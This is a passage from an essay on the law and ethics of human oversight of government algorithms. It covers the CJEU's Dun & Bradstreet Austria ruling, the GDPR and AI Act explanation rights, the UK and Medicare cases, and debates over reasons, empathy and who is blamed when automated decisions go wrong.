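In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The explanation was useless to her because it seemed to describe a different assessment from the one that led to the refusal.

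An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough to CK, but she received nothing more. A Viennese court then had to decide what the company must hand over. Its expert thought CK needed the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought she needed a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was true.

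In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot describe a method that would have produced a different result, or refuse to explain because the method is too complex. But the court did not adopt the list of disclosures proposed by an expert in the case, because it thought that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be short and clear enough for most people to understand. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant, CK, how far different data would have changed her result.

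The housing office could give an explanation like this. Suppose the family has four points, for overcrowding and a child under five, and Band 2 starts at six. The caseworker could tell the mother that five years' residence would have added two points and moved the family up. She would then know it was worth looking for the old tenancy agreement. However, serious disrepair or a medical need would also have been enough. If the caseworker mentions only the residence rule and the real mistake is a missing medical certificate, the explanation is true but the mother will look for the wrong document.

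The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must instead give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. A similar arrangement in Wisconsin would have let the justices examine the COMPAS formula without publishing it.

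The right to have a score explained depends on the decision being automated in the sense of Article 22 of the GDPR. If an official plays a real part in the decision, the person may lose that right, even if the official cannot explain the score. An agency that improves its human oversight could therefore have to give people less information about its algorithm. However, the GDPR's wording leaves some room to argue for a wider right, and national law may still require reasons.

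In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This clarification matters more to lenders than to public bodies, which would still need a law to authorise their automated decisions.

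### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions in which an official plays a real part. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, which develops the system | Design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
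| 26 | The deployer, such as an agency that uses it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer | Explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 |

Article 26 would rule out an arrangement like the one in Australian home care, where assessors have the training but not the authority to change a funding level. It would be harder to apply to Allegheny County, which gave its supervisors authority but deliberately told staff very little about how the tool calculated its scores. Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret an output correctly. A provider could argue that this only means knowing what a score of 15 predicts, while a screener might say she also needs to know what produced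 it. Neither article mentions time to review outputs, though the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires could include it.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Green cites research in which people kept over-relying on automated systems after training and explicit instructions to check them.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks beforehand. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will supervise and certify AI systems. The later date of 2 August 2028 applies to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

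The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to apply already, because Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, does not list it among the postponed provisions. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An agency that receives a request for an explanation before then might answer that none of its systems is high-risk yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

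Once fully in effect, Article 86 could fill part of the gap left by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of a system's output. But it may require less explanation than that judgment does. An agency might comply by describing the system's role ("it proposed Band 3 and an official agreed") without saying which facts led to Band 3. The Act also may not cover programs that only apply rules written by people, as the housing points program does, whereas the GDPR does not distinguish between these programs and others.

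The 2026 amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes the updates as small. The European Parliament and Council justified the change partly by the burden on smaller businesses, but the change applies equally to a national tax authority with thousands of officials.

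### Britain's test and an immigration tool

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

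This puts the regulator's view of rubber-stamping into statute. But the Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. A public body can generally make them if it informs the person, lets her comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnicity. So a decision made without meaningful involvement by an official is often still lawful if the public body offers these safeguards. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could lower the standard.

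The Home Office's tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) would be a difficult test of the new rules. It recommends which immigration cases officials should pursue and what to do next, including in cases where someone may be removed from the country. Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials could reportedly accept a recommendation by clicking a button, without explaining why, but to reject one they had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons. The Home Office said that the tool followed rules and did not learn from data, and that a person remained responsible for every decision.

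Requiring officials to explain rejections does not make their involvement meaningless. Allegheny County also required supervisors to explain overrides, with good reason, since an official might reject a recommendation out of prejudice. But when only rejections need an explanation, officials have an incentive to accept. If an official has sixty cases in a day and each rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance, rejecting twelve adds an hour to her work. The Home Office could remove this incentive by asking for a short reason for every decision, or by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

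A court applying the British test would ask whether officials opened the file before clicking, whether they knew what had prompted the recommendations, and how often they rejected them. It would also have to decide whether moving a case up the queue affects someone significantly enough for the rules to apply. Because the tool reportedly uses data on health and ethnicity, its use might come under the stricter limits if there is no meaningful human involvement.

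### Medicare's clinicians

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but agencies sometimes promise that a person will make the decisions in a particular programme. Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states in January 2026. Under the model, technology companies use AI to review requests to cover certain treatments, such as nerve stimulators and some knee operations, before Medicare pays for them. The agency that runs Medicare promised that licensed clinicians would make every decision not to pay.

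Software can therefore speed up an approval, but only a clinician can issue a refusal. This uses human effort better than in IPIC, where whoever disagrees with the tool has to do the work. It requires a human check on the decisions most likely to harm the patient, although a mistaken approval can also waste money or lead to an unnecessary operation.

However, the clinicians work for companies whose pay depends partly on how much spending they prevent, so a clinician with the knowledge and authority to approve a request may still feel pressure to refuse it. The promise also does not cover delay. A patient can wait weeks for an answer without a clinician looking at her case, because a delay is not a refusal.

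The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the government for records about WISeR in March 2026. According to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026), records EFF had released earlier showed delays, denials of care, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. On 27 October, EFF published more than 800 further pages. EFF campaigns for stricter limits on automated decisions, so its interpretation deserves some caution, but the records came from the government.

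Reports of harm do not show whether the clinicians considered the requests they refused. The most useful figures would be how long they spent on each refusal and how often they approved a request that the software had marked as doubtful. If they almost never approved such requests, Medicare could keep its promise in every case and patients would still gain little from it.

### Green's case against oversight policies

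Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means. Fourteen emphasised the official's discretion, and ten of these concerned American risk tools such as COMPAS and the Allegheny County tool. The other seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely, though they suggested that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

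He argues that the evidence supports none of these hopes. People who can override algorithms usually make the results worse, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. People also tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures, often without noticing. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were.

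If oversight does not work, requiring it may do harm, because it makes a poor algorithm look safe enough to use. Green thinks an agency that expects its officials to correct an algorithm constantly should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Oversight also lets leaders and suppliers blame the officials who use the algorithm. After facial recognition software in Detroit led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man, the police chief and the companies involved blamed the officers' poor investigation. The officers had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the software, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

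Green wants institutions, rather than individual officials, to provide the main check on algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a report justifying its use. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the technology. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous testing and openness about how it works.

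| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Sentencing requires a lot of discretion, and the COMPAS formula was secret, so under this scheme Judge Horne should not have seen the score. A well-tested program could decide a simple student grant alone, and adding an official might only introduce mistakes.

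An agency that wanted people to make decisions with the help of an algorithm would first have to show that this improved the decisions. It could begin with inexpensive experiments on members of the public and then test the officials who would use the system. After launch, it would monitor when officials overrode the algorithm and check for racial disparities in those overrides. European agencies often lack the ethnicity data needed for that check, but the 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow those using high-risk systems to process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

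The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green bases this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. American federal agencies could adapt the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

This process would probably have exposed the main weakness of Australia's home-care algorithm, because the health department would have had to test the calculation as well as the questions, and justify forbidding assessors to correct the result.

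### What individual oversight can still do

The best argument for individual oversight is that officials can catch problems no review could have foreseen. A report on the design of Allegheny County's model might well have missed the faulty database queries, but staff limited their effects in individual cases. However, an institution that routinely compared scores with the original data could have found the underlying fault much sooner.

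Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but cites a larger body of less encouraging research, much of it on people who had no information beyond what the algorithm used. Grimon and Mills later ran a trial in which access to a score reduced child injuries. Their result is more favourable to oversight, and it also supports Green's demand for a trial before an agency relies on people and an algorithm working together.

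Public approval also has weaknesses. The Dutch campaign against benefit fraud had strong political support, so elected politicians might well have approved the risk classification model in 2013. A family from an unpopular minority may have a better chance with one conscientious official than with a majority vote. Green's bans would help only if the same politicians adopted them.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) try to combine the two kinds of oversight in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report by two American advocacy organisations, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They agree with Green that an agency should first ask whether an algorithm is suitable at all, but they also want people involved in individual decisions. They think oversight should include the power to change, suspend or end the use of a system, and that benefit recipients should have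 a say from the planning stage onwards. Parents given such a say might have told the Dutch tax authority early on that they could not find out what was wrong with their applications.

They also recommend training, screens that give reviewers the information they need, and jobs designed so that staff have time to disagree. These proposals are sensible but not well tested. The report partly acknowledges this, noting how little research there is on what oversight should look like in practice. Elsewhere, however, it states that human oversight improves results and reduces bias, citing Green's article, which argues nearly the opposite.

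Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's most demanding recommendation is to pay for oversight properly. If an agency decides a million claims a year and each full-time reviewer works 1,650 hours, it would need about 50 reviewers to spend five minutes on every claim and about 200 to spend twenty. They point out that agencies often adopt AI to increase efficiency. An agency that bought the software to save on salaries has a strong reason to settle for five minutes.

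## Must an official understand the basis of a decision?

More staff and time help officials only if they have something besides a score to examine. A reviewer with twenty minutes for each claim may still see just the score, and if the claimant asks why she lost, the reviewer can only reply that the agency trusts the program. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that answer is adequate.

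### The argument from reasons

Those who think it inadequate usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A public body that uses its power over someone owes that person a justification.
2. The justification must give the grounds on which the body actually acted, so that the person can challenge them.
3. An official who cannot check an output does not know its grounds. She can offer only its supposed rationality, meaning her belief that the system is sound.
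4. So if the output settles the case, she cannot give the person the justification that the public body owes.

The duty to justify rests on respect as well as accuracy. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), argue that giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can think for herself. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, illustrates this with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. One treats slaves, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing. The other treats free citizens, discussing the illness with the patient and prescribing only once the patient agrees. Even if both prescribe the same medicine, only the free citizen has had a chance to understand the treatment or object to it.

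The grounds an official gives must be the actual ones, because invented reasons defeat the purpose of giving any. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, an English appeal court said that the losing party should know why they lost, and that having to write reasons makes a judge attend to the evidence. A reason made up afterwards does neither. Tasioulas adds that a decision can agree with the law by coincidence. Lex Machina, a program that predicts the results of American patent cases, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. It may predict the winner correctly, but a court should not decide a patent case on the basis of who represented the parties.

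Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a case in which officials could not find the grounds for a decision. Colorado's benefits software prompted caseworkers to say whether a homeless person applying for food stamps was a "beggar", although neither federal nor state policy required the question. The software kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result. If it refused someone, a caseworker could not tell whether the cause was a wrong fact about her or a rule that a programmer had invented. Citron recommended that officials who hear appeals explain in detail how far they relied on a computer's findings, but without such a record, officials in Colorado could have explained very little.

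The argument does not apply to every algorithm. *Big Data in Public Administration* mentions an algorithm that allocates primary school places in Cambridge. It puts children in care first, then children in the catchment area with a sibling at the school, and so on down a short list. An official who refuses a place can tell the parents which rule their child failed to meet, and the parents can reply that the official has the wrong address. The argument also has little force where the output made no difference to the decision, as the Wisconsin court believed of Loomis's risk score.

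The philosopher John Danaher extended the worry from individuals to the public in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that government loses legitimacy if people can no longer follow or take part in its decision-making. He doubted that resisting such systems or adapting to them would solve the problem without giving up other things we value. Citing him, *Big Data in Public Administration* warns that experts in machine learning could become a "separate and superior caste". Officials would then be in much the same position as the citizens who ask them for an explanation.

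### A blood test and a risk score

One reply is that officials routinely rely on things they do not understand. A judge convicts a drunk driver on a laboratory's alcohol measurement without knowing how the test works. A benefits officer accepts a cardiologist's report that she could not have written. If this is acceptable, it is unclear why a judge should have to understand a risk score.

Suppose the legal limit is 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and the laboratory reports 110. It regularly tests samples of known strength, and its results are almost never wrong by more than 6 milligrams. The judge can be nearly certain that the driver was over the limit. She can tell him the result, the limit and the margin of error. If he disagrees, he can ask another laboratory to test the rest of the sample, or argue that someone mixed up the tubes.

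Suppose a defendant has a risk score of eight. Researchers have followed 1,000 local people with that score, and police arrested 600 of them again within two years. This is much better evidence than the Wisconsin court had about COMPAS. But the other 400 were not arrested, and the judge cannot tell from the score whether this defendant would be like them. He has no second sample to send for testing, because the score predicts something that has not happened yet. If she imprisons him, nobody will find out what he would have done if released.

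| What validation would have to show | Blood-alcohol test | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| It measures what the law is concerned with | The offence consists of driving with too much alcohol in the blood | The score may predict arrests, which are not the same as crimes |
| Its errors are small and known | The laboratory tests samples of known strength | Researchers must follow local people for years, and check each group separately |
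| Another sound test would agree | A second laboratory gets nearly the same figure | Equally accurate models may rank the same person differently |
| Someone can catch a mistake in this case | A technician can test the sample again | The defendant can correct the inputs, but nobody can check the prediction in advance |

The third row is easy to overlook. If two laboratories' results for a driver's blood differed as much as the two university admissions models' results for applicants did, no court would convict the driver on either result.

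The comparison suggests that the judge's ignorance of chemistry is harmless because other people can check the result. Sarid and Ben-Zvi similarly call an algorithm inscrutable if nobody can independently verify its prediction when it is made. On their account, facial recognition doesn't raise this problem, however complex the software, because a person can compare the two photographs.

Validation is still useful. With the follow-up study, the judge could tell the defendant that six in ten people with his score were rearrested, which is a real reason for concern and much better than saying that the program is reliable. Whether a 60% chance of rearrest justifies prison is a moral and legal question that testing cannot answer. The same figure might be enough for a smaller decision, such as whether a probation officer should phone him every week.

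Defenders of risk scores can fairly object that a judge who predicts without one also relies on a group, the defendants she remembers, and that nobody has validated her predictions. This is a good reason to prefer a tested score to her intuition as evidence. But a judge can give the defendant a reason that he can answer, which a score on its own does not. If she says that his two missed court dates worried her, he can explain that he was in hospital.

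Experts differ from scores for the same reason. The benefits officer can ask the cardiologist which test result led to her conclusion, and the claimant can see another cardiologist. American judges must also exclude unreliable scientific testimony, partly because jurors may be unable to recognise it. Citron reasons that if courts can exclude such testimony, agencies can at least warn the officials who hear appeals that computers make mistakes.

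An official might still say that she has good reason to rely on the program, even though she does not know why it produced this result. Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule have defended agencies that act on indirect reasons of this kind, for example when the evidence does not favour any option and someone has to choose. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that an algorithm's prediction is different, because the evidence did favour one result and the person affected does not hear what that evidence was. This shows a drawback of relying on the program, but they accept that greater speed and accuracy may often outweigh it.

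### Are human minds any clearer?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through her brain, and people are often mistaken about what influenced them. The researchers suggested that if we accept her decisions anyway, we may be asking too much of algorithms.

The usual answer is that when people ask someone for her reasons, they don't want an explanation of what happened in her brain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi give the example of a person who cannot digest milk and refuses a cake because he wrongly believes it contains some. A brain scan might explain why he shook his head, but his reason was the milk, and a friend who knows the recipe can correct him. Courts are interested in reasons of this sort. When the US Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, it asked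 what had actually persuaded the commerce secretary and concluded that his official reason was contrived.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi admit that people sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not, but they think we can usually take an explanation at face value. They may be too trusting, since the caseworkers in Douglas County seemed to rationalise their disagreements with the score, and Judge Horne gave two different accounts of how much Loomis's score had mattered.

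A better defence of human reasons is that they are useful even when they are not completely sincere. Suppose a housing officer dislikes a family and decides against them, giving as her reason that they have lived in the municipality for less than five years. If they produce an old tenancy agreement, her stated reason fails, whatever her real one was. She also has to apply the five-year rule to the next family, even if she likes them. A family told only that it is in "Band 3" has no stated reason to disprove or hold her to.

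Zerilli and colleagues still wanted algorithms to be explained, but in the way people explain their decisions to each other, by giving reasons rather than describing the machine's inner workings. This is close to what the argument from reasons requires. Such explanations are hard to produce truthfully. Tasioulas describes a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by relying on whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation "because of the snow" would have been true and would have shown the user not to trust the model, while "because of the shape of its muzzle" would have sounded much more sensible but been false. Some systems use a separate program to write the explanation afterwards, which makes this kind of mistake easier to make.

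A more reliable solution is to use a model that people can read. Researchers cited by Sarid and Ben-Zvi found that simple, readable models predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Other researchers believe that agencies generally have to give up some accuracy to get an explanation. An agency can find out by testing both kinds of model on its own records. If the readable model is as accurate, the agency has no good reason to give its officials the less readable one.

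### How much the law requires

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr believe that agencies can already meet the demands of American administrative law when they use algorithms. They think an agency can usually justify using an algorithm by explaining in general terms what it is for and how it works, and showing that it works as intended. Agencies justify their use of ordinary instruments in much the same way. An inspector who fines a company for storing meat at too high a temperature has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but she doesn't have to explain how it works.

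This may well be right about American law, since American judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. English law has no general duty to give reasons either, although judges increasingly expect them unless an agency can justify not giving them. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but only for decisions that count as automated.

A lawful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi imagine an official who refuses a man a benefit without using an algorithm. When he asks why, she tells him who appointed her, under which law, and what she does to avoid bias. Her answer is true and partly reassuring, but he still doesn't know what was wrong with his claim. A general description of an algorithm leaves him in the same position. Aziz Huq, whom they quote, argues that machine decisions do have grounds, which the designers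 supplied long before anyone applied them to a particular person. That is a good answer for a legislator who wants to know whether the system is sensible, but it doesn't tell the claimant whether the system made a mistake about him.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi think an official is in a stronger legal position if a statute requires her to use the algorithm, because she can then show how her decision follows from her duty. This may help the applicant very little. In Australian home care, a delegate can cite the rules that bind her and still be unable to explain the funding level.

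Cost is another reason people rarely get a full explanation. American courts weigh the benefit of an extra safeguard against its expense, under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Suppose a woman loses a benefit worth $4,000, and an expert would charge $40,000 to examine the program. A judge who considers only her case will refuse to make the agency pay. Citron points out that a software fault affects everyone the software is applied to, and that programmers have to correct it only once. If the same fault has cost 500 people $4,000 each, finding it protects $2 million. Even with a one in ten chance of finding it, the examination is worth $200,000 on average, or five times its price. Judges should therefore count all the cases that the program will decide.

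Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about the combined effect of unexplained decisions. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who described the "disenchantment" of the modern world. He meant that modern people believe they could find out how the things around them work if they wanted to, even if they don't understand all of them now. Sarid and Ben-Zvi warn of a "re-enchantment", in which people lose this belief about their own government because algorithms that nobody can follow decide so many questions about benefits, bail and immigration. This could happen even while officials assure people that government has never been more rational.

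They warn that it could happen but don't predict that it will, and they cannot say how many such decisions it would take. People also found government baffling long before machine learning. But an agency can apply Weber's standard in practice by asking whether anyone on its staff could find out why a particular person got a particular result. In several of the cases above, the main obstacle was secrecy or poor record-keeping, which governments could fix without any advance in computer science.

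An official doesn't need to understand the computation behind an output. But before using it against someone, she should be able to find out which facts affected the result, whether changing one of them would have changed it, and how often such results are wrong. If she can't, someone else whom the affected person can contact should be able to.

### The human touch

A decision can be harsh even when it is fully explained. An official might know exactly why a family lost its benefit and tell them clearly, but have no way to consider that the father was in intensive care when the form was due.

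Many people want a person to decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Offenders who worked with the psychologist Mandeep Dhami told her they wanted "that human touch", though Dhami would prefer the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have a point. A human judge can commit herself to a decision and answer for it to the person in front of her, which no present machine can do. He leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for this.

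Reuben Binns offers a different argument, based on what he calls individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. An algorithm that learns from earlier cases cannot do this, however many facts it uses, because it treats each person as another example of a pattern. Binns concludes that individual justice requires human judgement. But individual justice is only one kind of justice, and it can conflict with others, such as treating similar people alike.

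In a 2022 article on the digital administrative state, Ranchordas argued for empathy, by which she means the ability to see a situation from another person's position. It matters most for people who struggle with online forms or make honest mistakes. She wants agencies to forgive such mistakes in some circumstances, and to design forms and systems with these people in mind. A French law of 2018 generally lets people correct a first mistake made in good faith without a penalty. Such a rule can provide forgiveness without relying on a kind official, and can help people whom no official would have noticed.

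Coglianese also values empathy but does not think officials have to make the decisions themselves to show it. He expects automation to make many decisions faster, fairer and more consistent. It could also free officials from paperwork, giving them more time to talk to people. He would therefore prefer a right to human empathy over a right to a human decision.

His proposal would keep the accuracy of a good algorithm and might make dealing with the government less miserable. But it separates the person who listens from whatever decides the case. Research has found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if officials treat them with respect. A sympathetic official with no power to change anything could therefore make a wrong decision easier to accept, which helps the agency but not the person affected. The official should at least be able to send the case back when she hears information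 that the system did not have.

The strongest objection to the human touch is that people apply it unevenly. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use as an example of unwanted variation between judges. Applications went to judges at random, yet one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so for many of them the choice of judge probably mattered more than anything they said. An algorithm would at least give the same application the same answer every time, although that answer could be wrong.

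Officials may also find it easier to sympathise with people like themselves. Suppose 100 families miss a deadline, and 20 of them have a good excuse. A rule without exceptions wrongly refuses all 20. If officials can make exceptions, they might accept 15 of the good excuses and 10 bad ones. That makes 15 mistakes instead of 20, with 5 families wrongly refused and 10 wrongly accepted. But the lower total does not help the 5 families wrongly refused, who might all belong to the same minority.

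Tasioulas replies that an official who departs from a rule for a good reason is not being inconsistent, because a family with a good excuse is in a different situation from a family without one. This is correct in principle, but in practice it depends on whether officials can recognise good reasons reliably, and the asylum figures suggest that this varies a great deal. An agency can test this by giving the same invented cases to several officials. If they make the same exceptions, they are probably responding to the facts, but if each makes different ones, the outcome depends on which official handles the case.

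In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq found no general justification for a right to have a human decide. Human decisions are not always more accurate, better reasoned or more attentive to the individual than a machine's. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 60 of every 100 people given a 60% chance of reoffending do reoffend.

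This is a convincing argument against requiring a person to make every decision. It is less convincing when the system never recorded the important fact, because a prediction can be well calibrated for a large group and still leave out what makes one member unusual. That member needs a person who can hear the missing fact and act on it. The hardship clause that the Dutch parliament adopted in the name of the *menselijke maat* gives officials a legal power to do this without making them decide every case by instinct.

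### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in the decision also provides someone to blame, as Green warned. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if she had little control over what went wrong. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The aircraft's speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at this.

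An official who signs for an algorithm can easily end up taking the blame for a bad decision. If a call screener in Allegheny County recommends against investigating a family with a risk score of 4 out of 20 and the child is later hurt, the county can say the score was only advice and she should have used her judgement. If the score was 19, it can say she ignored a warning. Australian law makes the home-care delegate responsible for a funding level she has no power to change.

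Following an algorithm can also protect an official from blame, as Albright suggested about bail judges. This encourages her to agree with the output, but her superiors may not defend her if the output was wrong.

Blaming only the designers would not solve the problem. Tasioulas distinguishes between answering for a system and answering for a particular decision. The people who build and choose a system can answer to the public for its general quality, but they have never heard of the person whose claim it rejected. Somebody should also be able to tell that person, "I decided this, and here is why." An official who cannot find out the grounds for a decision can say only that she made it. If Citron's rule required her to explain her reliance on the computer, but the agency gave her no information about it, the rule would mostly produce further evidence against her.

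It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to control. The official would answer for whether she read the file, listened to the person and reported any doubts. The agency head would answer for choosing and testing the system, and for how much time and information the staff had. A supplier would answer for hiding any fault it knew about.

But a lack of control does not excuse everything. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, McDonald did not know about the use of ChatGPT, and DOGE overruled him, but he knew that other people were making decisions the law had assigned to him. He could have refused to let them put his name on the letters.
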